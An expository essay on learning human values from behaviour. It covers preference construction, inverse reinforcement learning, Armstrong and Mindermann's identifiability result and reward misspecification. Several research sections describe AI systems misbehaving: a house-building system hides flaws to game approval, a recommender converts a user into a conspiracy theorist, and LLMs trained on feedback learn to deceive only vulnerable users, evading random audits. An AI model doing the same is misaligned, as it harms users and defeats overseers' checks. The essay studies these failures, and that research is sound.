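People can also be wrong about which option they chose. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants picked the more attractive face from two photographs. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The same group later got similar results with jams and teas.

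Missing a swap doesn't prove that a participant had no preference. She may have found the two faces almost equally attractive or been too polite to object. In a follow-up by the same group, which is harder to dismiss, participants who had received the wrong face became more likely to pick it when they saw the pair again. Their false belief about the earlier choice seems to have served as a precedent, much as the first price did in the noise experiments. Kanwal and Tran note that choosing changes later preferences mostly when the initial preference is weak or uncertain.

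### Stable preferences, reported with error

The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but make mistakes when they report them. Some evidence for this view comes from Ariely and colleagues themselves. In one of their experiments, participants took an amount between $0.41 and $9.97 from their social security numbers before naming a price for listening to several minutes of noise. Those with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76. Everyone then ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk had gone off. The number had no detectable effect on the ranking.

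So participants may have known how annoying the noise was and been unsure only how to convert annoyance into dollars. If so, much of the stable view would still hold, but the assistant would still lack the exchange rate between noise and money that it needs to decide which offers to accept.

On this view, errors can't be purely random. About 44 people heard each version of the question in the first noise experiment, so independent errors would have largely cancelled out in the averages. The question must have pushed everyone in a group the same way. The group that had seen no number asked for 44 cents, but that may not be the true value. All the participants had also seen a chart of the payments on offer, which ran from 5 to 100 cents with low amounts more common, and the chart may have acted as an anchor too.

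The effect of the first number did not fade with experience, though the experiment lasted only 25 minutes. This is evidence against the idea that people have a stable value and merely lack practice in stating it. The order of the numbers also mattered, which it should not if people treat them as information about what the noise is worth. Ariely and colleagues tested this on 44 students with three different noises and three hypothetical payments. Half the students saw 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half saw 90, 50 and then 10. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three numbers, but the first still outweighed the latest. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63.

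A better test would bring people back after they had forgotten their earlier answers and give them a new random number. A stable preference should pull their prices back towards the old level. If each session's first answer creates the preference, prices should follow the new number instead, and should be just as orderly as before. A researcher could also check whether choices, prices and rankings agree once each method's known bias is removed. (Calling the effect of a social security number a bias already relies on people's shared judgement that it has nothing to do with wine.)

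The two views may each be right about different preferences. For example, almost everyone can decide whether they would rather drink wine or vinegar without relying on a random number.

### Watching someone who is still learning

A person can also have stable preferences and not yet know what they are. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service may try every genre before finding out that she likes thrillers best. A learner that assumes a fixed policy will count her early experiments as evidence of her tastes.

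*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically. The agent has a fixed reward function and discovers it by acting and receiving rewards. An observer sees only the actions. What the observer can find out depends on how the agent learns.

The agent may have "no regret", meaning that its average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify a good action simply by guessing that the agent's last action is its favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from acting on these guesses is at most 1 more than the agent's. But the observer may learn nothing else. An agent that always watches thrillers might find all other films worthless, or might like every genre equally. Both reward functions fit its behaviour, however long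 the observer watches.

The other possibility is that the agent follows the noisy-rational formula, using estimates of the rewards that get closer to the truth over time. It keeps choosing inferior options occasionally, and how often it does so reveals how much worse they are. With two options, the observer can estimate the difference in reward from the share of choices that went to each:

$$R(\text{thriller}) - R(\text{comedy}) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{\text{share of thrillers}}{\text{share of comedies}}$$

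Suppose β is 1 and thrillers are worth one unit more to the viewer. For the first 100 evenings she believes the genres are equally good and picks each half the time. After that she knows the true difference and picks thrillers 73 per cent of the time. The observer's estimate of the difference is 0.47 after 200 evenings, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The early evenings distort the estimate for a long time, but their effect eventually disappears. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges on the true values with any number of options, and when the agent moves between different situations, provided that the agent's own errors shrink fast enough. They conjecture, but have not yet proved, that an observer could predict such an agent's choice probabilities with similar accuracy.

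The proof needs the strong assumptions that the observer knows β and that the reward function never changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the noisy-rational formula is a poor model of limited human reasoning, since it requires the agent to estimate values precisely and then choose imprecisely. The early choices lose their influence on the observer's estimate only because the later ones don't depend on them. If the viewer's first choices set precedents, as the first prices did in the noise experiments, more data would make the observer more confident in a preference that began by accident.

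### Do people infer their own values?

People often talk as if they were learning about their values. Someone might pursue a career for years and then decide that she had been following a social script. An essay on the forum LessWrong takes such remarks fairly literally and proposes that the brain treats felt reward, such as pleasure or disgust, as evidence about the person's values, and updates its beliefs about those values as it would any other beliefs.

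In the essay's example, a man tries a dish called escamoles and enjoys it, so he concludes that he values it. Then he learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his estimate of how much he values the dish. When someone tells him that they are healthy, he raises the estimate without feeling any new reward, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he considers his built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which would have produced disgust anyway, so the disgust is weaker evidence about his values than he had thought.

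Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose he starts 30 per cent confident that eating larvae goes against his values, and thinks there is a separate 20 per cent chance that he has a built-in aversion. Either would cause disgust, and nothing else would. The chance of feeling disgust is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so when he feels it, his confidence rises to 0.30/0.44, or 68 per cent. If he then becomes certain of the aversion, his confidence falls back to 30 per cent.

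This would make a person's feelings better evidence than her choices in some cases, but only if the value learner could tell which feelings to explain away. Some readers of the essay doubted that there is a fact about which feelings those are. Suppose a woman who loves singing gets no pleasure from it while she is ill. She could say that illness has interfered with the signal or that she values singing only when she is healthy, and both descriptions fit everything she will ever feel. Another reader objected that someone who tries a food and dislikes it has learned about the food, whereas a teenager who outgrows an ideal has changed his values without discovering anything about the old ones.

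The essay accepts that there may be no "real values" behind the feelings, and claims only that people reason as though there were. It compares values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen, which doesn't exist anywhere else but which a viewer can still study and make predictions about. If half the screen turns blue, the viewer would naturally conclude that the television is faulty. The essay adds that a useful quantity in a model can remain slightly uncertain even after all the data are in. That seems a fair defence of talking about values, but it doesn't settle the singer's case. Two people with the same feelings and different starting assumptions could reach different conclusions about what they value, and a value learner would have to adopt somebody's assumptions.

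### A system that hides the flaws

So far the learner has only watched. The MIRI post that criticised CIRL has a third example, in which the AI system corrupts its own evidence. The system builds houses, and a person either approves each house or has it torn down. If it builds openly, 80 per cent of the houses are flawless and she can see what is wrong with the others. It can also build in a manipulative way that hides any flaw. The system is unsure how she feels about this:

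| | Open, approved | Manipulative, approved | Torn down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1: she hates manipulation | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2: she likes manipulation | 10 | 11 | 0 |

Building openly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 per house. Because CIRL assumes optimal play, the system predicts that she will tear down a manipulative house under hypothesis 1 and approve it under hypothesis 2. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the first manipulative house is worth only 5.5. But the system also predicts that her response will reveal which hypothesis is true, and under hypothesis 2 it could then earn 11 instead of 8 on every later house. With three or more houses to build, the system's expected total is higher if it starts with a manipulative one.

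The person can't see the hidden flaws, so she approves the house. The system infers that she likes being manipulated and builds every later house the same way, for an expected reward of 11 each time. If she hates manipulation, each house is worth −100 to her.

A more accurate planner would prevent this. If the system took into account that she approves whatever looks sound, it would expect her approval under both hypotheses and learn nothing from it. A manipulative house would then have an average value of −44.5, so the system would build openly.

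### Which of a person's selves to serve

In the house example, her values stay the same and only her beliefs about the house are wrong. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider AI systems that can change what a person values. In their model, each of the system's actions affects both the state of the world and the person's current reward function. The difficulty is that the same event can then have different values, depending on which of the person's reward functions is used to evaluate it.

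Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before he is converted, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Afterwards, he rates each further showing at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets a total of 0 after two showings and 100 after three. It will therefore convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since they add up clicks from users whose tastes may be changing.

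Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each:

| Which evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system converts Bob because later ratings outweigh the first |
| The person's at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The person's at the start | It keeps her from changing her mind, even for good reasons |
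| The one she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her values improve |
| Hers at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| Hers at the next step only | The system serves clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which one that is |
| Every one she could come to have | Doing nothing is often the only option left |

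Serving the initial reward function is unsafe, even though the system gains nothing directly by changing it. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him until he becomes one. He then hates the life, rating each further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

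The last row of the table applies the minimal test for the three-ordering agent to a person's possible selves. The system may act only if no reward function the person has or could come to have rates the result as worse than doing nothing. Bob's present self objects to conspiracy theories, so the system must leave him alone. The same rule could stop a tutor from encouraging a bored pupil who would later be grateful.

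Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems welcome. If Bob dreaded exercise and came to love it, many people would want the system to persist. The numbers alone therefore can't determine which self the system should serve. The analysis also assumes the system already knows all the reward functions and how its actions change them, so better value learning would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which self counts.

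Later work suggests that training can produce harmful influence without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often real people would be manipulated or deceived.

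Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and propose limits on how they do so. One limit is on how dissatisfied a person is in retrospect, judged by the preferences they end up with. Bob's case would pass this test once he had become a conspiracy theorist, so the test could not work without their separate limit on manipulation.

Another limit restricts conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. An assistant could reduce the smoker's inner conflict by helping her quit or, probably more easily, by persuading her that she never really wanted to.

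## Why complete knowledge of behaviour does not separate values from mistakes

Many of the errors in the previous sections look like the result of too little data. The assistant saw the smoker on only five evenings, and an observer could correct its picture of the film lover's tastes by watching her for longer. Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" removes the shortage of data by giving the learner a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, along with unlimited computing power. The learner has to find any reasonable account of what the person wants, even an approximate one.

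Nobody could build such a table. If each observation were the answer to a yes-or-no question, the table would need more than 10³⁰ rows just for sequences of 100 observations. But Christiano considers the problem wide open even with the table, and thinks it would still be very tough if the person were making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe. The table covers everything she would do, including what she would say if asked what she wants, but it doesn't mark any of the entries as mistakes.

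The table already predicts her perfectly, so a system that followed it could only imitate her. Christiano therefore calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He expects ordinary AI progress to produce good predictions of human behaviour anyway, so the error model is the part that needs separate work. Cognitive science might eventually supply one, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

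### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into mathematics. They treat a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a person's policy if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly and ask which pairs are compatible with it.

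Knowing a person's complete policy does not rule out any reward function, because for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The smoker's complete policy is therefore compatible with her caring only about collecting umbrellas, provided that her planning errors produce exactly that policy.

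The result doesn't depend on a planner that ignores its input. Suppose a person faces three situations with two possible actions in each. A reward function can favour either action in each situation, which gives eight possible patterns (ignoring ties). If the learner knows that she always takes the better action, her behaviour fits only one pattern. If the learner doesn't know when she errs, all eight fit, because for each pattern there is a planner that takes the better action where the pattern matches her behaviour and the worse one elsewhere.

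Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do, so behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, but an assistant doesn't need to know it. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. Watching more environments doesn't help separate values from mistakes, because the person's policy π already includes what they would do in every environment.

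Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. In their version, a person's behaviour can't establish what she wants without some assumption about how she plans.

### Five accounts of one smoker

The table gives five compatible pairs for a small part of the smoker's policy. In each cell, the first number is the reward for what she does and the second is the reward for the alternative.

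| What she does | Sensible | Sign-flipped | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning: walks past the shop (could buy) | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Evening, with a craving: buys (could walk past) | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Friend asks if she wants to quit: says yes (could say no) | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Planner | Takes the higher reward, except during a craving | Takes the lower reward, except during a craving | Follows her policy whatever the rewards are | Always takes the higher reward | Always takes the lower reward |

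In the sensible account, she wants to quit but gives in to cravings. The indifferent account pairs the planner from the proof with a reward function that is zero everywhere. In the greedy account, the reward function gives 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-greedy account reverses both the rewards and the planner, so the reversals cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three planner-reward pairs degenerate.

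The same reversal works on any pair (p, R). If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p, −R) gives the same policy as (p, R). Reversing the sensible account gives the sign-flipped column, in which a woman wants to smoke, fails every morning to buy cigarettes, succeeds only when she has a craving, and then gives her friend the wrong answer.

An assistant would act very differently depending on which account it accepted. Under the sensible account, it would suggest a route home that avoids the shop. Under the sign-flipped one, it would help her buy cigarettes in the morning too. Under the greedy one, she never makes a mistake, so there is nothing to improve. Under the anti-greedy one, it would try to get her to do the opposite of everything she does. Under the indifferent one, it would have no reason to do or avoid anything.

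### How much an assistant could lose

The regret of an assistant's policy is how much less total reward it earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). According to the theorem, if the true reward function could be anything, every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

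The proof compares a reward function with its negative. Choose the R that has the widest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. Suppose the assistant's policy earns V under R, so its regret is M − V. If the true reward function is −R instead, every total changes sign. The best possible total is now −m and the assistant earns −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to

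$$(M - V) + (V - m) = M - m$$

M − m is the largest possible regret, and at least one of the two must be half of it or more.

With three situations and rewards between −1 and 1, M is 3 and m is −3. An assistant that serves R perfectly has a regret of 0 if R is correct and 6 if −R is correct. An assistant that tosses a coin in each situation has an expected regret of 3 in either case, and no policy can guarantee a lower expected regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) finds a similar limit when regret is measured as a proportion of the value attainable under each reward function. If the set of candidate reward functions is rich enough, any policy can lose at least half of that value.

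Everitt and colleagues studied agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. In their example, a robot might suspect that the high reward it gets from standing in the shower is an error. Being cautious and baking cakes instead doesn't help, because the cake reward might be the error and the shower reward correct.

But the bound describes the worst case. If the assistant had good reason to be 99 per cent confident in R over −R, serving R would have an expected regret of only 0.06. *Formalize the meaning of "a value system for a physicalist agent"*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility of a compromise in which the system considers a whole class of models of human irrationality and picks a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. In the table, the sensible and greedy accounts differ only about the evening, so an assistant could safely act on the other two rows. But if the class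 also includes the sign-flipped account, all three agree on none of the rows, so the compromise works only if someone has already excluded that account.

### Why simplicity isn't enough

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer the simpler ones. The umbrella story seems needlessly complicated, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out and leave the sensible account.

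Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of a pair as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the standard prior based on this measure, each extra bit of length halves a pair's probability.

The three degenerate pairs are provably always close in complexity to the simplest compatible pair. Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair is 1,000,000 bits long. A programmer could add a few lines that apply its planner to its reward function, which gives the policy. A few more lines could define a reward of 1 for following that policy and 0 for anything else, and attach the greedy planner. If these additions take 200 bits, the greedy pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. The other degenerate pairs can be built with equally short additions, and adding two minus signs turns any pair into its sign-flipped version.

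The proof requires a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express these few operations briefly. A language could instead represent the sensible pair by the single symbol 0 and make every other pair extremely long, but its designer would already have to know the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. The pairs' relative probabilities depend heavily on whether this is true. If the sensible pair took 1,010,000 bits in the example, it would start out at least 2⁹⁸⁰⁰ times less probable than the greedy pair. But the sensible pair might be the shortest, with the greedy pair up to 200 bits longer because its program is built from the sensible one. The sensible pair could then be up to 2²⁰⁰ times more probable than the greedy pair. The theorem is consistent with both possibilities.

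The main argument for the conjecture is that a sensible pair contains a detailed description of a person's mistakes. For example, it would have to imply how far an irrelevant number shifts what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate pairs this description is trivial, because she is never wrong under the indifferent and greedy pairs and always wrong under the anti-greedy one. A program that produces both her policy and a complicated description of her mistakes should be longer than one that produces only her policy, unless a short calculation can derive the description from the policy.

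Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that there is a simple rule for separating values from mistakes, partly because people's judgements about mistakes vary so much. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. An account of someone's mistakes would therefore depend partly on who wrote it. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

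Critics have replied that these arguments would also count against physics. The history of the universe could be explained by the true laws and starting conditions, or by an empty start and a law stating that exactly this history happens. The second account is hardly longer than the first, because it can use the true laws to generate the history. Physicists haven't finished finding the true laws, but nobody concludes that simplicity is useless to them. The critics argue that showing the sensible pair is complicated isn't enough, because the shortest program for a human policy must also be complicated and might compute the policy from that pair.

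The objection exposes a gap in the argument. But simplicity could separate values from mistakes only if the shortest description of a person's behaviour consisted of one set of values and one process for pursuing them. That seems unlikely, given the evidence about stored values, cravings and preferences that form during choice. A short description would probably have many parts, and somebody would still have to decide which of them count as values.

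Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-flipped pair is still a problem. A programmer can write a table of costs instead of a table of rewards, and "minimise" instead of "maximise", without making the program any longer. If one version were ten bits shorter, it would start out about 1,000 times more probable, which would be enough for an assistant to act on. But that difference would depend on the choice of programming language and would not be evidence about the smoker.

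Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes both pairs but could still allow a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in the mornings and the greedy one in the evenings. The proofs are about the length of programs, so they are only weak evidence about the methods engineers use to keep neural networks simple.

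### A machine with three buttons

Armstrong gives an example in which the observer knows the agent's entire program. A machine can press either of two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider controls a third, X. The machine starts by pressing B(0) every turn. Each time the outsider presses X, the machine switches to pressing the other button.

The machine may want to press B(0), in which case X interferes with it, as coercive brain surgery would interfere with a person. It may want to press B(1), in which case X frees it, as a person might be freed from social obligations. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing. Suppose the machine runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X once, after the sixth. The machine then presses the button it prefers on six turns by the first account, four by the second and all ten by the third.

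Someone who wanted to help the machine would never press X under the first account and would press it immediately under the second. Under the third, pressing it would make no difference. The program is only a few lines long, so there is nothing left to discover that could settle which account is right. The smoker's craving raises the same question, since it might override what she wants or change what she wants.

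One reader asked why these three accounts are more natural than saying that the machine wants as many button presses of either kind as possible, or that it wants nothing. The names "surgery" and "obligations" make the three accounts seem natural, but the person telling the story supplied those names.

### Looking inside the brain

People are more complex than the button machine, and a policy leaves out how a brain produces behaviour. Two programs can produce the same behaviour in different ways, so a learner could look for the simplest account of the brain's workings rather than of its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's own example suggests that this could help.

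Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only a pair of tens in his hand could beat hers. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites in this situation.

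Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each motive. In one, Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who could read the program would know which motive Alice had, although both programs produce the same choice on this hand.

This concession matters because it means that even complete knowledge of what a person would do leaves out some facts about her. But the programs are easy to read only because each has a variable named "P_win". Without that name, an observer would have to work out which quantity represents the chance of winning, and nothing in a brain is labelled. Looking inside therefore narrows the possible accounts, but the observer still has to interpret what is there.

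### Evolution and limited computation

Another reply is that evolution would not have produced an anti-rational planner. Some researchers go further and explain many biases as good uses of limited brainpower in the environments where people evolved. If they are right, a learner could rule out most planners before observing anyone.

Natural selection acts on behaviour, however, and compatible pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. A creature that perfectly minimises −R leaves as many offspring as one that perfectly maximises R. To exclude the first, a learner must already know which goals evolution gave the creature. The obvious candidate is reproduction. Christiano thinks this is the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising, but not the answer anyone is looking for. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's,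 and that deriving planners this way looks extremely difficult in practice.

Knowing the brain's limits doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair stays near minimum complexity even when complexity includes running time, because its planner computes only the policy. The other two pairs also stay near the minimum if their planners can read the reward function's code and take a shortcut. Knowledge of evolution and the brain's limits could still be very useful to a learner that already had a rough idea of what people want.

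### People understand each other

Most people who heard the smoker's story would agree that she probably wants to quit. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about values and mistakes that do not come from behaviour alone, since the theorem applies to human observers too. They call these normative assumptions.

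This reply leaves value learning possible. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) takes the result to mean that designers must put some assumptions into the system. He describes the result as neither irrelevant nor a form of radical scepticism, and leaves open whether a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for the system to work out the rest.

A system cannot learn the assumptions just by reading what people have written about themselves, because writing is also behaviour, like the smoker's answer to her friend. Armstrong points out that a learner could treat everyone as perfectly rational and every book as an act with some purpose, much as a cynical listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. A psychology textbook would then help the learner predict psychologists, but it would not help the learner identify which choices are mistakes.

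Researchers who study choices often report more success. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn each other's values, claims that the values behind a choice "can be recovered from the choice itself" in fine detail. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the method starts with a model of how people choose. It suggests that a learner given such a model can infer a lot from ordinary data, but a good fit to that data doesn't show that the model is right.

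### Later formal work

A more recent result makes the same point about data without mentioning planners. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same records of a person's life, although the best action for her is different in each. Any method that relies only on the records chooses each action with the same probability in both worlds, so its probabilities of being right in the two worlds can't add up to more than 1. In at least one world it is therefore wrong at least half the time, however long the records are.

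According to the paper, experiments, justified assumptions or "direct, reliable preference declarations" could distinguish the two worlds. Experiments help when the records are incomplete, but the lookup table already contains the outcome of every experiment on the person's behaviour. A declaration helps only if the learner has grounds for calling it reliable, which requires an assumption about the person's planner.

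Other researchers avoid the problem by assuming a particular planner. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues put a simplicity prior on goals and assumed that an agent takes the best action except for occasional random ones. That assumption excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. They wanted to judge whether something is pursuing a goal or is "just a device". Their planner would be wrong for a person with systematic biases.

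Even when the planner and the rewards are both fixed, the agent's beliefs remain undetermined. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that always does what it believes is best and whose rewards the observer can see. In their example, the system has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, and then has to treat people who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. From the data, an observer can tell only that the advantage the system expects from one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, so it might prefer either. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in new circumstances like these. Behaviour can therefore narrow the possibilities, but it often leaves more than one.

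A proposal from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be an agent, tries to exclude the degenerate pairs by a general rule. It asks how short a program could be and still achieve a goal at least as well as the person does. Subtracting the length of the goal's own description gives a score, which is high when a simple goal takes a complicated policy to achieve so well. (The full definition also subtracts a cost for the beliefs that it attributes to the person.)

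Suppose the smoker's policy takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, "stay healthy" takes 1,000, and no program shorter than 600,000 bits would keep her as healthy as she keeps herself. "Stay healthy" then scores 599,000. The greedy pair's reward function takes about 1,000,000 bits, and only her own policy satisfies it fully, so it scores about zero. The all-zero reward function also scores about zero, because doing nothing satisfies it as well as her policy does. The anti-greedy reward function scores about −1,000,000, because no policy satisfies it less than hers. "Be as unhealthy as possible" also fails, because a very short program could damage her health more than she does.

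This removes all four unwanted accounts by assuming that people want whatever their behaviour is unusually good at achieving, which is a fairly demanding normative assumption. A smoker who plans every evening around her next cigarette, and never gets as far as making a plan to quit, might score higher on smoking than on health.

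## How accurate the model of the person must be

Once the designers of a value learner have settled on normative assumptions, even the most realistic planner they can write down will be wrong in places, because nobody has a complete theory of how people choose. Misspecification is the mismatch between the planner a learning method assumes and the one the person has. If small mismatches cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, designers can make steady progress by improving their model of human psychology. But if a tiny mismatch can reverse the result, a more realistic planner may be no safer than a crude one until it is almost perfect.

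### Biases that reveal what people want

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people in *Human irrationality* because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They started with a planner that maximises total reward and changed one part of its calculation at a time. This produced eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, hyperbolic discounting, looking only a few steps ahead, overestimating one's control over chance events, and expecting good outcomes too often. They also varied the strength of each.

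The simulated people first acted in 20 small random worlds with ten states and two actions. The learner knew the correct planner and applied Bayes' rule to up to 30 steps of behaviour to infer which of 64 possible reward functions a person had. At their most helpful strength, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality revealed more about the rewards than rational behaviour did, although Chan and colleagues had expected rational behaviour to be the most informative. The exception was a distorted sense of the size of gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

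A second set of simulations, on a five-by-five grid with holes in the ice, gave similar results and showed how a bias can make a person's values easier to infer. A rational walker always detoured around a hole to reach a reward of 4. A walker who looked only five steps ahead went to a nearer spot if it was worth 1 to her, but not if it was worth nothing. Her path therefore revealed whether she valued the nearer spot, which the rational walker's path did not.

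In the third domain, a simulated driver with one of four possible reward functions merged into traffic. When the driver looked seven steps ahead, it merged between the same two cars whichever reward function it had, and the learner typically gave the true one a probability of 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing. When the driver looked only three steps ahead, the figure was 50 per cent, because a driver whose reward function put enough weight on speed now went off the road to overtake, which helped the learner identify that reward function.

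These benefits depend on having the right planner. When the learner assumed noisy rationality for people with other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. Suppose a woman who looks only four steps ahead goes to a café two steps away and never considers one she would like more, six steps away. A noisy-rational learner might become 95 per cent confident that she prefers the nearer café. It would then give her true preference a probability of only 5 per cent, whereas a learner that started with even odds and ignored her choice would still give it 50 per cent.

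A learner that modelled her as short-sighted could get the details wrong and still avoid this error. If it assumed she looked three steps ahead, or five, it would infer that she hadn't considered the farther café, and would draw no conclusion about which café she preferred. If it assumed she looked six steps ahead, it would make the original mistake. Chan and colleagues' simulations fit this pattern. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noise. Even assuming a related bias helped, such as a low discount factor for someone who actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

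### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can vary continuously, the error in the rewards is not always proportionate to the error in the planner.

Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and the learner assumes she is noisily rational. She is, except that if she likes low settings, she is a billion times more likely than the learner expects to choose a setting in a tiny region at the top of the dial. If that region is a trillionth of the dial wide, she will land in it only about once in 1,700 choices, so the learner's model of her is almost perfect. But if the learner sees only one choice and it falls in that region, the learner will conclude that she likes high settings, when her true planner makes it far more likely that she likes low ones.

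Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice, because the person's bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the data and nowhere near them. They then prove a more encouraging result. Write θ* for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the learner's estimate. Under certain conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

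D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares the person's choices with the model's predictions, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant c measures how quickly the observed behaviour becomes less probable as the estimate moves away from the best fit. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error in the rewards is at most 0.2. Halving that limit requires reducing D to a quarter of its value.

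The main condition is that once an action becomes less popular as an outcome's value rises, further increases in that value can't make it popular again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a three-by-three grid, where moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

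The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for a person whose discount factor differs from the one in the model. On a grid like the ones in their experiments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98 in the model, that limit is about 670 for a person whose factor is 0.97. The squared error in their experiments could not exceed 9, so the bound adds no information unless c is above about 150.

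Their experiments were more reassuring than this calculation. They simulated people who overestimated their control or undervalued the future in three grid worlds, and people who misjudged the physics or were still learning in a spacecraft-landing game. In each case, small errors in the model of the person were accompanied by small errors in the inferred rewards.

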